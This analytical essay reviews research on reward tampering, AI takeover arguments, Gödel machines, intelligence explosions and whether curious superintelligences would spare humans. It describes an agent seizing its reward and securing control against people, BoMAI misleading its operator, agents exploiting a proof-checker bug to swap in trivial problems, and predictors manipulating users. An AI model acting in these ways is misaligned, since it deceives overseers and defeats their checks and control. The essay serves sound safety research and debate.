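In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent around a short horizon. They warned that an agent without this limit could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its life by taking over the world and neutralising everyone who might interfere. They called this "the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave", and wrote that AIXI would eventually do it. This contradicted Hutter's guess seven years earlier that AIXI would probably not hack its reward.

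Their design is called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. Its computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. It plans only for the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps give no reward. By the time BoMAI's text can affect the outside world, the operator has already given every reward it was planning for, so it gains nothing from power outside the room.

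Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI would eventually earn at least as much reward as the human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes while it learns. The proof assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true description of the world and the mentor's behaviour. No real computer could run BoMAI with hypotheses that broad.

The proof of safety is harder because BoMAI could misunderstand its own situation. It might treat its reward as the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could change after the door opens. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into arranging the change. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues made BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. They assumed that an accurate model in which outside events affect the current rewards needs more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen. On this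 assumption, if the penalty for using memory is severe enough, BoMAI will almost certainly eventually settle permanently on harmless models.

The guarantee applies only "in the end", which is a serious limitation because the theorem doesn't cover how long this takes or what BoMAI might do before then. In the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen wrote that he suspected the agent would be unambitious for its whole life but had not shown it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a follow-up, still had only informal arguments about the early period. The evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. It comes from a public leaderboard of game-playing agents, where Cohen and colleagues found that among the better agents, those for larger environments used more memory.

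BoMAI could also mislead the person in the room, because it gets rewards for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues thought people could fix this by trial and error, since a bad answer would not be an existential danger. Trial and error is reasonable for an answer the operator can test safely, but riskier for a plan that people carry out after leaving the room. A wrong plan could do a lot of harm even if BoMAI gained nothing from the result.

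### From tampering to extinction

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) asked what a capable agent would conclude from the rewards it had received. Suppose a box displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera sends this number to the agent as its reward. The agent might conclude that its goal is a high number on the box, or a high number in front of the camera. Everything it has seen fits both ideas equally well. But it can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent has learned that it can ignore both the box and the state of the world.

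The argument that this would end in catastrophe has six premises:

1. An advanced agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, so it will think of the camera as well as the box.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts accordingly.
3. It doesn't have a strong built-in preference for the goal its designers intended.
4. The experiment is cheap whichever idea is true.
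5. An agent with enough possible actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including taking lasting control of its reward.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat weaker ones in any contest it is possible to win.

The first four premises imply that the agent will tamper with its reward, and the last two that the result will be disastrous. After seizing its reward, the agent still benefits from making its control more secure. The earlier agent with a 1,000-step plan has 995 steps left after seizing the channel. If people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping it at each step, it can expect about 630 more rewards. If it cuts that chance to 1 in 10,000, it can expect about 947. There may always be another precaution it could take, and each one uses energy and materials. According to an account by the University of Oxford, the researchers concluded that such an agent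 would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

Premise 3 is probably the easiest to avoid. People usually learn from language that an exam mark is supposed to reflect knowledge, and a machine trained on the same language might start with a strong bias towards the intended meaning. However, many people cheat even though they understand this. Premise 5 is the most doubtful, because there are many things that no theorem rules out but nobody can do in practice. An agent might be able to cover a camera and still have no realistic way to defeat an army.

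Cohen was confident in the premises. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he gave a 10 per cent chance that, if developers ignored the problem and built agents capable of taking over the world, every such agent would violate at least one premise. He described his figures as deliberately optimistic. In The Decoder, he and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". This claim is much stronger than anything in Hutter's 2012 paper, but it applies only to agents that learn from rewards and plan far ahead.

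Hutter has also looked for designs that avoid the problem. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter proposed in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that an agent should judge future plans by its current reward function. If that function rewards a clean house, a plan to replace it with one that rewards doing nothing will score badly, because the house will stay dirty. This removes the incentive to rewrite the function, but the agent might still feed it false information about the house.

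In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard addressed false information by defining the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw observations. For example, a fake picture of a clean house is worthless to an agent that knows it is fake. This approach requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argued that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler disasters anyway, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer might die trying to dry their hair.

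The most optimistic proposal is to train machines to imitate people instead of to maximise a reward. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argued that advanced machines trained this way would probably not cause human extinction, and answered six arguments to the contrary. Most of these arguments involved some part of the imitator developing its own aims. An accurate imitator should be about as safe as the people it copies, but making it much more capable than them would be hard, so developers might be tempted to add a reward.

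### Objections to reasoning from AIXI

No real machine can be AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations. Schmidhuber published a "speed prior" in 2002 that can make a version of the theory computable, but Genewein and colleagues write that such versions remain impractical. It is therefore hard to say when a real machine would start to tamper. A limited agent might never think of it, or might try it clumsily and get caught. But its limits give it no reason to avoid tampering, and if it is still trying to maximise reward, improving it would make it behave more like the ideal agent.

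AIXI's relationship to the world is also unrealistic. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who acts on his world from outside like someone playing a video game, with Emmy, who is made of the same material as her world. AIXI is like Alexei. It considers only computable worlds, and because it isn't computable, none of them can contain it. It therefore can't properly represent the possibility that somebody will unplug it or destroy its memory. This weakens the argument that it would protect itself, but an agent that doesn't understand its own hardware might wreck it or its surroundings by accident. AIXI could also still learn that threatening a teacher brings reward.

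For the same reason, AIXI can't represent other AIXIs, so the original theory could not describe the society that Hutter had hoped to study with it. According to Genewein and colleagues, researchers addressed both problems in 2025 by extending the theory to agents that are part of their world and can reason about other universal agents. The extended theory makes it possible to study how such agents would treat one another, a question Hutter listed in 2012, but it doesn't imply that they would treat people well.

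A more practical objection is that trained machines may not pursue reward at all. AIXI maximises reward by definition, but developers use reward to adjust a network during training, and the finished network may have some other aim. A program rewarded for winning at chess might just try to win at chess. Cohen accepted this example in his essay, but argued that it doesn't extend to an agent that has to do well in many unfamiliar settings. He imagined putting an agent into one new video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To succeed, it would have to work out what produces reward in each game and then do it. Once it had learned that this works, it would probably do the same elsewhere.

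Cohen's opponents pointed out that people don't devote their lives to maximising dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. He replied that people also have innate instincts, so human behaviour is a poor guide to how a machine that learns only from rewards would act. The video-game example shows that a capable agent must be able to pursue reward, but not that it will always want to. A monk can understand that narcotics would feel wonderful and still refuse them, but developers can't assume that training will produce an agent with the same restraint.

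Advanced AI might not be an agent. In their 2018 review, Everitt and colleagues report the researcher Eric Drexler's suggestion that a collection of specialised tools could automate AI research and reach superhuman ability without any part of it planning towards a goal. The results about tampering would not apply to such a system. Others doubted that developers would stop at tools, since an agent can take over more work and competing organisations would want that advantage.

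Genewein and colleagues compare language models to the predictor inside AIXI, as Legg did when speaking to Patel, but they consider it an open question how far today's agents plan as AIXI does. They also acknowledge that universal AI has not been the main source of recent progress. A pure predictor has no reward to seize, so the tampering results become relevant when developers train it to pursue rewards over long tasks. That training makes it more useful and also more like AIXI.

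Even the way AIXI makes predictions may be flawed. The 2018 review describes an argument by the researcher Paul Christiano that AIXI's weighting of hypotheses is "malign". Some short programs might simulate whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants. If the inhabitants worked out that somebody was using such programs to make predictions, they might make their own program predict correctly for a long time and then mislead the user at an important moment. Everitt and colleagues thought it unclear how far this would affect any practical agent. Today's models don't search through all possible programs, so the argument is a weaker reason for concern than reward tampering.

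### How far the results support each view

The tampering results fill part of a gap in Legg's thesis, which did not explain how a powerful machine might come to have bad intentions. A reward-maximiser can be dangerous without being hostile to people if it plans far ahead, has a realistic way to control its reward, and people could get in its way. The 2018 review adds that the Legg-Hutter score measures what matters for control, because the more intelligent of two agents with conflicting goals will typically win. This argument is plausible but informal, since the score averages over all computable worlds and the conflict would happen in just one. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, point out that the score also covers cooperative tasks. A machine with a top score would therefore be able to cooperate, but might not choose to.

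None of this supports a particular probability of extinction, or Legg's ranking of AI above engineered pathogens, because both depend on what people build and how carefully. The 2017 paper also raises a problem for the remedy Legg later described to Patel, an AI that reasons carefully about ethics before it acts. An agent that tries to do the right thing can still fail if it has no reliable evidence of what people value. Learning from many independent sources, as the paper proposes, would be a sensible addition to his proposal.

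This work changed Hutter's views the most. He now has a specific argument that one type of machine would probably be fatal, and designs he thinks would be much safer. The work does not affect his older argument about selection among machines.

The results are awkward for Schmidhuber because they count against expecting a reward-maximiser to lose interest in people, at least while people can still interfere with its reward. He could reply that the machines he has in mind would want to learn about the world, which would give them different reasons for keeping people around or ignoring them. The results are not evidence against his forecast that machines will outgrow humans and spread through space.

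## Whether self-improving machines would advance suddenly

A machine that tampers with its reward would be much less dangerous if people had years to study clumsy early versions before a competent one arrived. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that then do the same, might not leave them that much time. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the moderately powerful ones. He also thinks the process would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, and that a single unaligned system could corrupt all its successors.

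Schmidhuber, Legg and Hutter took different views of how fast self-improving machines would advance. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber said a jump to superhuman intelligence within hours or days was highly likely in the next few decades, citing his own group's designs. Legg expected people to take the first AGI well beyond the human level, but didn't know how fast it would improve itself after that. He said this "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even ideal algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from extra computing power. In his 2012 paper, Hutter raised the more basic question of what it would mean for intelligence to explode, given that machines can become much faster without becoming more intelligent.

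Schmidhuber's is the only one of these answers that depends on particular designs, and the most important of them is the Gödel machine.

### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a computer that may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The initial program has two parts that run side by side. A problem-solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for improvements.

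The proof searcher works from axioms that describe each instruction's effect on the hardware and the resources it uses, the designers' knowledge of the environment, the machine's utility function, and the initial program itself. Including the program isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own code.

The searcher generates proofs from these axioms by running many small programs that write proofs, giving shorter programs more time. It looks for a rewrite and a proof that running the rewrite now would bring more expected utility than leaving the program unchanged. When it finds both, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite may replace the problem-solver, the proof searcher or even the utility function, but the machine will adopt a new utility function only if the change is provably better according to the old one.

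Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route to the supermarket. But it can easily prove that leaving now is better than its old plan for the evening, so it rewrites that part of the plan and works out the details later.

He proved that each of these rewrites is "globally optimal" in a fairly narrow sense. If the machine leaves its program as it is, it continues to search, so the value of waiting includes any better rewrite that the search would find later. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 per step. One rewrite would double its earnings to 2,000 but delete the proof searcher. If the search would otherwise find a way to earn 3 per step after another 100 steps, waiting is worth 100 + 2,700, or 2,800. With sound axioms, the machine can't prove that the early rewrite is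 better, so it waits.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may never be able to prove that some useful rewrites are useful. A real machine will also miss rewrites whose proofs take too long to find. A rewrite doesn't have to make the machine more intelligent, either. If the best way to earn reward is to press one lever forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. Another machine might spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware. Both would be optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, so the theorem alone is no reason to expect a jump in intelligence within days.

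### HSEARCH and its additive constant

Schmidhuber suggested starting a Gödel machine with HSEARCH, the search algorithm that Hutter developed at IDSIA. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) showed that HSEARCH solves any precisely specified problem almost as fast as the best program that provably solves it, even if nobody knows that program.

HSEARCH does three things at once. It spends 10 per cent of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for any that show that some program solves the problem within a certain time limit. It spends another 10 per cent calculating these limits for the case at hand. The remaining 80 per cent goes to running whichever program has the best limit so far. For an input x, its total running time is at most

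$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\,\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

Here p is any program that provably solves the problem, and t_p(x) is its proven time limit. The middle term is the time needed to calculate that limit, and the additive constant c_p is the time needed to find the proof. Because c_p doesn't depend on x, it hardly matters for sufficiently large inputs. Schmidhuber gives a factor only slightly above 1 where Hutter's paper has 5, but this difference is trivial compared with c_p.

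The constant more than doubles with each bit added to the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula gives more than 10^302 steps. A computer performing 10^18 operations per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. Hutter admitted that the constant somewhat spoils the algorithm's practical use.

Schmidhuber was much more cheerful about it. He told Kruel that a blueprint already existed for an AI that would solve almost all problems almost as quickly as if it already knew the best algorithm, because almost all imaginable problems are big enough to make the constant overhead negligible. This is true in the mathematical sense in which almost all whole numbers have more than a trillion digits, but the problems people want to solve are the exceptions. Schmidhuber conceded that many real-world problems are too small, and called this the only reason not to give up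 computer science research.

Schmidhuber hoped that a Gödel machine would remove the constant by rewriting its own search. That is possible in principle, and some simple rewrites have short proofs. But the machine has to find its first proof with its initial search, and he wrote that such searches typically involve slowdowns far greater than 10^1000. His high estimate therefore depended on somebody finding a practical shortcut, which neither his theorem nor Hutter's provides.

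### Doublings that take less and less time

Hutter thought that the most compelling argument for a singularity came from Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of induction is part of AIXI. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs as capable as people take over the research. After two years the AIs run twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three:

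$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots=4\text{ years}$$

After ten doublings, computers would be 1,024 times faster, and less than a day and a half of the four years would remain.

Hutter noted that growth had accelerated sharply before. Hanson estimated that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after farming began, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. He thought superhuman intelligence might shorten the doubling time to a month or even a week. Two accelerations are not much to extrapolate from, but they show that a long period of steady growth can end.

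The weakness in Solomonoff's argument is that he counts only the time spent thinking, although building the new computers also takes time. Ord calls the time needed for one full round of improvement the generation time. He proves that, however large the gains in each round, growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough.

Suppose manufacturing takes three months of each two-year round and nobody can shorten it. Ten doublings then take about six years instead of four, and each later one takes a little over three months. Computers would still become nearly 16 times faster every year, which most people would call sudden. But the growth would be exponential, without a singularity, and people would have about three months to examine each generation before the next. Ord finds a similar pattern plausible, in which growth accelerates as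 machines take over the research, settles into a faster exponential and eventually levels off.

### Faster machines and more intelligent ones

Hutter doubted that a rapid increase in speed would necessarily be an explosion of intelligence. If a whole simulated world ran twice as fast, its inhabitants would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. If just one agent ran faster, it would have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. But it would get less new information per hour of thought, so there might be a limit to how much it could gain. Using the extra computing power to add inhabitants would not make any of them cleverer. A larger society might be more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems to be, but Hutter saw no clear sign that decisions improve with the number of people who make them.

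He is right that speed and intelligence are different, since people are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster. But this difference should give little reassurance to people living alongside such machines, because a thousand researchers of ordinary ability, running at a thousand times human speed, would do a million years' worth of thinking in one year. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, now find it hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast human-level AIs would add up to a superintelligence.

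Hutter's other doubt was about whether intelligence can increase without limit. The Legg-Hutter score has a maximum, which AIXI attains and no computable agent can reach. He compared this to chess, where a perfect strategy exists but is far too expensive to calculate. Suppose that perfect play has an intelligence of 1, and that the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. As t approaches 1, the programs approach perfection and nothing explodes. But if one measures intelligence as 1/(1 − t) instead, the same programs produce a singularity:

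| Intelligence on the original scale | Intelligence on the new scale |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

Hutter thought the original scale was more plausible, because a program that scores 0.001 higher than another is only slightly more intelligent. On this view, the singularity is purely theoretical.

The new scale can have a practical meaning, though. If t is a machine's chance of doing a task correctly, 1/(1 − t) is the average number of tasks it attempts up to and including its first mistake. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A machine that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete the project about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it will succeed more than a third of the time.

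This supports Hutter's suggestion that a tiny advantage near the ceiling could decide which agents survive or hold power. He compared this to sports in which a split second decides who wins, but admitted that the analogy was weak. Long projects are a better analogy. A limit on the score therefore doesn't imply a similar limit on what a machine can achieve, especially against people who score well below that limit.

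Ord similarly argues that a model with an infinite METR time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. The horizon's recent growth is good evidence of rapid progress in software work, but that growth could continue without any explosion in general intelligence.

### Four pathways and seven frictions

Legg and Hutter returned to the question in *From AGI to ASI*, which they and 12 colleagues first posted in June 2026 and have since revised. They describe four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could scale up current methods, discover fundamentally different ones, combine many AGIs into organisations or markets, or use AI to improve AI. All four could happen at once, and progress on one would often help the others.

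Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The product, rounded down, is a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", or ten-billion-fold in a decade. Nobody knows how much ability this would add. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, progress will be steady and rather slow. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it will grow exponentially, and self-improvement could make it grow faster still.

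They also think of self-improvement more broadly than Schmidhuber did in his work on the Gödel machine. Besides writing better code for their successors, AIs can produce better training data for them, or divide up the work and become more efficient as specialists. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by learning from games against itself, while its basic design stayed the same.

Seven frictions might slow or stop all this, and each has something that could offset it.

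| Friction | What could offset it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations and AI-generated data |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Income from AI and more efficient methods |
| Large neural networks aren't enough | New methods, perhaps developed with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | Large numbers of artificial researchers |
| AIs can't form concepts that humans lack | Groups of AIs, or learning from direct experience |
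| Nobody can measure superhuman general ability | Tests that AIs help to create and mark |
| People slow AI down deliberately | Economic and military competition |

The rising difficulty of research is the easiest obstacle to measure. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by taking computers off other work. The copies would still have to wait for experiments and for factories to make new chips. Genewein and colleagues suspect that this obstacle will be minor if AI gets good enough to do useful research. That seems right for work on software but less so for hardware.

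Measurement may be the more serious problem, because a machine can't reliably improve itself if it can't tell which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott. A Gödel machine is meant to avoid this by accepting only changes it can prove are useful, but it could still accept a bad change if its axioms were wrong or its checker had a bug.

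Genewein and colleagues conclude that self-improvement could explode, fizzle out quickly or do anything in between. This is very close to what Legg told Kruel in 2011, but they explain much more fully what might determine the outcome. Their conclusion doesn't rule out the jump that Schmidhuber expected, but the need for experiments and new hardware makes an advance over hours or days less likely than one over months or years. Legg and Hutter may each lean further in one direction than this joint conclusion.

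### Gödel machines without proofs

Schmidhuber's design had no feasible implementation until capable language-model agents arrived, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Researchers then made the idea practical by replacing proofs with tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that starts with a single coding agent, a language model with software tools. The system selects an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the new agent on programming problems. The archive keeps many of these agents, so the system can return to one that looked unpromising but might lead to better ones. The score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages.

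Later in 2025, Schmidhuber co-wrote a paper on a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses the problem that the best agent so far may not be the best one to build on. Suppose one agent solves 50 per cent of the problems but its descendants average 45, while another solves 40 per cent and its descendants average 55. The second looks like the better ancestor, so the system rates agents by how well all their descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this measure could do everything a Gödel machine does. In practice, the system has to estimate the value from the descendants it has tested. One of its agents matched the best human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the same test.

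These results support Schmidhuber's belief that programs could usefully rewrite themselves, and show that they can do so without waiting for proofs. But they are weak evidence for a sudden jump, because the agents change the software around a language model but not the model itself. Ord thinks that an agent repeatedly redesigning such software might make some progress, but is very unlikely to take off while the model stays the same. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents also can't change the procedure that selects and tests them. Some newer systems, such as Hyperagents, let agents edit how they modify themselves.

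Dropping the proofs also removes the main safeguard in Schmidhuber's design. A change can raise a test score and still cause harm that the test doesn't measure, as the bug at the simulated conference showed.

### The pace inside Google DeepMind

More direct evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which employs Legg and uses AI to build AI. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

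Faster coding speeds up only the part of research that consists of coding. If coding takes up 30 per cent of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the whole project gets only about 1.4 times faster.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). His statement and the October report could both be true. AI may be contributing much more while research gets harder, so that overall progress stays on trend, or the pace may have changed since the report. The report is the better evidence because it included measurements.

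The October report supports Legg's answer, since people were still doing much of the work of improving the machines. Kavukcuoglu's remark is somewhat closer to Schmidhuber's answer, but the self-improvement he describes is part of a company's ordinary development work, not a machine transforming itself in a few days. Neither helps answer Hutter's question of whether intelligence has an upper limit.

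The months before a sudden jump might also look much like this. Ord shows that nobody can tell from a limited period of growth whether a process will eventually explode, and he suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. If these fell from months to days, Schmidhuber's answer would look much more plausible.

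## Whether superintelligent machines would leave humans alone

Schmidhuber expects superintelligent machines to have better things to do than harm people. According to Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence*, he talked for hours with Elon Musk, who had suggested that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear warheads. He tried to calm Musk's fears by saying that machines more intelligent than people would at some point lose interest in humans.

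He explained this most fully in 2018, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*. He said AIs would be curious scientists, fascinated at first by life and by the civilisation that produced them. Once they understood these things they would lose interest, as anybody does, and other AIs would become their most interesting sources of information. They would also realise that almost all matter and energy is beyond Earth, and go there. He thought this would give humans, in the long run, "some sort of protection through lack of interest on the other side".

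This reassurance combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others. He claims that machines will be curious, and that curiosity will lead them to protect life while they study it. He also claims that they will later attend to one another and leave people alone, and that space has so many resources that they will not need to compete for Earth.

The claim about curiosity is the easiest to accept, at least in a limited form. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with many different goals will seek information because it helps them achieve those goals. But they may stop seeking it when it stops being useful. Similarly, a young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain. Schmidhuber expects a more lasting curiosity. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial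 Intelligence* (2024), he said that AIs that were not free to set their own goals would not become as smart as AIs that were. If he is right, developers have a reason to build curious machines, but they also have reasons to build machines with other goals.

### Fascination and indifference

A machine could be fascinated by people and later lose interest, just as a student can read everything about Napoleon and then move on. While fascinated, it would keep people so that it could study them. Once indifferent, it would leave them alone because it wanted nothing from them. That would remove one motive for harming people but give the machine no motive to keep them alive.

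Schmidhuber wrote in his Scientific American essay that some AIs would remain fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". They could reach that understanding quickly. If human scientists needed 10,000 years to understand life, machines that did a million years' worth of thinking in one year would do the same amount of thinking in less than four days. Experiments would take longer, but more intelligent machines would still generally finish sooner, so this fascination would protect humans least from the most capable machines.

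Being interested in something is also different from caring about it. In his interview with The Hindu, Schmidhuber compared teaching ethics to an AI with raising children, who learn by playing and exploring. He said that adults punish children who burn ants with a lens. Such a child is curious about ants, but the punishment makes the ants safer. Biologists likewise dissect animals that fascinate them. A curious machine would therefore need another motive to treat people well.

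One of his other beliefs does support the idea that superintelligent machines would protect humans. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that humans may be the first civilisation within the few hundred million light years that astronomers can reliably observe. Life on Earth would then be the only example of its kind within reach, and even a machine with a purely scientific interest in it would be careful with it. But such a machine might be content to keep a few thousand people in a reserve, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

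### How curiosity leads to boredom

Schmidhuber has a mathematical theory of why curious agents lose interest. It rewards them for compression progress, the number of bits saved when an agent learns to describe its past data more briefly. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), he proposed that an agent should store everything it observes and keep looking for shorter descriptions of it. Data that the agent can compress seems regular to it, and therefore beautiful. But he wrote that "known beauty is boring", and defined interestingness as the rate at which the data becomes more beautiful. In simplified form, the reward at time t is

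$$r_t=C(p_{t-1},h_t)-C(p_t,h_t)$$

Here h is everything the agent has observed so far, p is its compression method, and C is the length of the compressed data in bits. Both terms use the same data, so the agent gets no reward just for collecting more data.

Suppose an agent needs 600,000 bits to store its films of falling objects. It then discovers a rule for how things fall that shortens them to 550,000 bits, so its reward is 50,000. Correcting the rule for air resistance shortens them to 548,000 bits and earns another 2,000. If no shorter description exists, the agent gets no further reward from these films, however long it studies them. Its total reward is 52,000, the difference between the first length and the last.

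An agent with this reward will therefore eventually stop getting reward from any fixed set of data. It also gets no reward from television static, which it can never compress. It gets the most reward from data that it can't compress well yet but soon will.

People could become boring to a machine that is rewarded for improving its methods of compression, even while their culture was still changing. They would keep producing new data, such as songs, feuds and inventions. But once the machine could describe each new song as briefly as possible without having to learn anything, more songs would bring it no reward.

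An agent's boredom with humans would not protect them, because the formula gives no reward for preserving something the agent has understood. Its continued interest may not protect them either. If watching a town yields 500 bits of progress a day and a laboratory on the same site would yield 1,000, an agent that cares only about compression progress has a reason to replace the town. Once the town yields nothing, even a laboratory that yields one bit a day is an improvement. The agent will spare the town only if it has an equally good site elsewhere, or if clearing this one would take more effort than the gain justifies.

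### Puzzles that need no people

Schmidhuber gave a talk on the subject at the 2009 Singularity Summit. According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, an online essay by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he concluded that people should try to build superintelligent AIs whose overriding goal was to find simple explanations of what they had observed. He thought such AIs would value science and art and, because humans produce both, would see humans as interesting and useful allies.

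Yudkowsky objected in the question session that an AI could satisfy this goal much more easily by building machines that produce long streams of random-looking data. Each machine would generate its stream from a short hidden number, called a seed, and later reveal the seed. The AI would then suddenly have a very simple explanation for a lot of complicated data.

Schmidhuber's formula would make this extremely rewarding. Suppose the stream is a million bits long, the seed is 128 bits and the program that generates the stream from the seed is 1,000 bits. Before the machine reveals the seed, the AI has to store the whole stream. Afterwards it needs only the program and the seed, so it saves 998,872 bits, almost 20 times its reward for discovering how things fall. A person would soon find the game hollow, but the AI can repeat it with new seeds as often as it likes and be rewarded each time.

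The AI researcher Moshe Looks also published caveats to Schmidhuber's principle in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010). Yudkowsky stated a more general conclusion in the title of a 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. One reader replied that efficient optimisers do show boredom when they explore mostly unexplored territory. That is probably true, but an agent that moves on when a search stops producing rewards would have no reason to leave a puzzle machine that rewards it every time.

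The objection is convincing against giving a superintelligence this formula as its only goal. It shows that a curious machine might not need people, even as a source of surprises, but not that an AI with puzzle machines would attack anyone, since it could run them in the asteroid belt. The objection is also weaker against Schmidhuber's later view that many kinds of AI will exist, with many different goals.

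### Agents that seek knowledge

A better design may avoid the puzzle machines. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, Hutter's "optimal scientist", gets its reward for reducing its uncertainty about the world, not for saving storage. Once it knows how the puzzle machine works, it can learn at most the 128 bits of the seed from the million-bit stream. If it treats the choice of seed as chance, it learns nothing and has no further incentive to use the machine.

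In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Orseau and colleagues describe two consequences that would matter to people. A knowledge-seeking agent would be averse to irreversible changes, and it would favour cooperation. The aversion makes sense because an agent that destroys a forest can never again run an experiment in it. Cooperation makes sense because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up. If one agent explains a theorem to another, both have it, whereas two agents can't burn the same barrel of oil.

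The best argument for Schmidhuber's early period of protection is that a curious machine has a reason to be careful with things it doesn't yet understand. But that reason weakens as the machine learns. If it could record every detail of a forest and simulate the rest, it would lose little information by cutting the forest down. Some informative experiments on people would also be cruel. And knowledge-seeking agents could still compete with people for resources, because the telescopes, computers and energy that produce knowledge are scarce even though knowledge itself is not.

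A knowledge-seeking agent would look for surprises, but a seemingly similar goal could have the opposite effect. Genewein and colleagues point out that a system built only to reduce its future prediction errors has an incentive to make the world easier to predict. It might manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

### Frogs, ants and anthills

Schmidhuber bases his claim that superintelligent machines would later become indifferent to humans on comparisons with animals. He told BCG that most beings are mainly interested in similar beings, with whom they can collaborate or compete, as politicians are in other politicians and frogs in other frogs. He also said that people are smarter than ants but do not try to kill them all, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its humans.

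When The Hindu asked whether people might go extinct like the Neanderthals, he said no and pointed out that there are still lots of frogs. But he acknowledged that humans had accidentally exterminated many species. That is a large concession, because most people who fear AI don't expect it to harm humans out of hatred. Frogs are not a very comforting example either. The second Global Amphibian Assessment found in 2023 that about two in five amphibian species were threatened with extinction, mainly for reasons other than human hostility.

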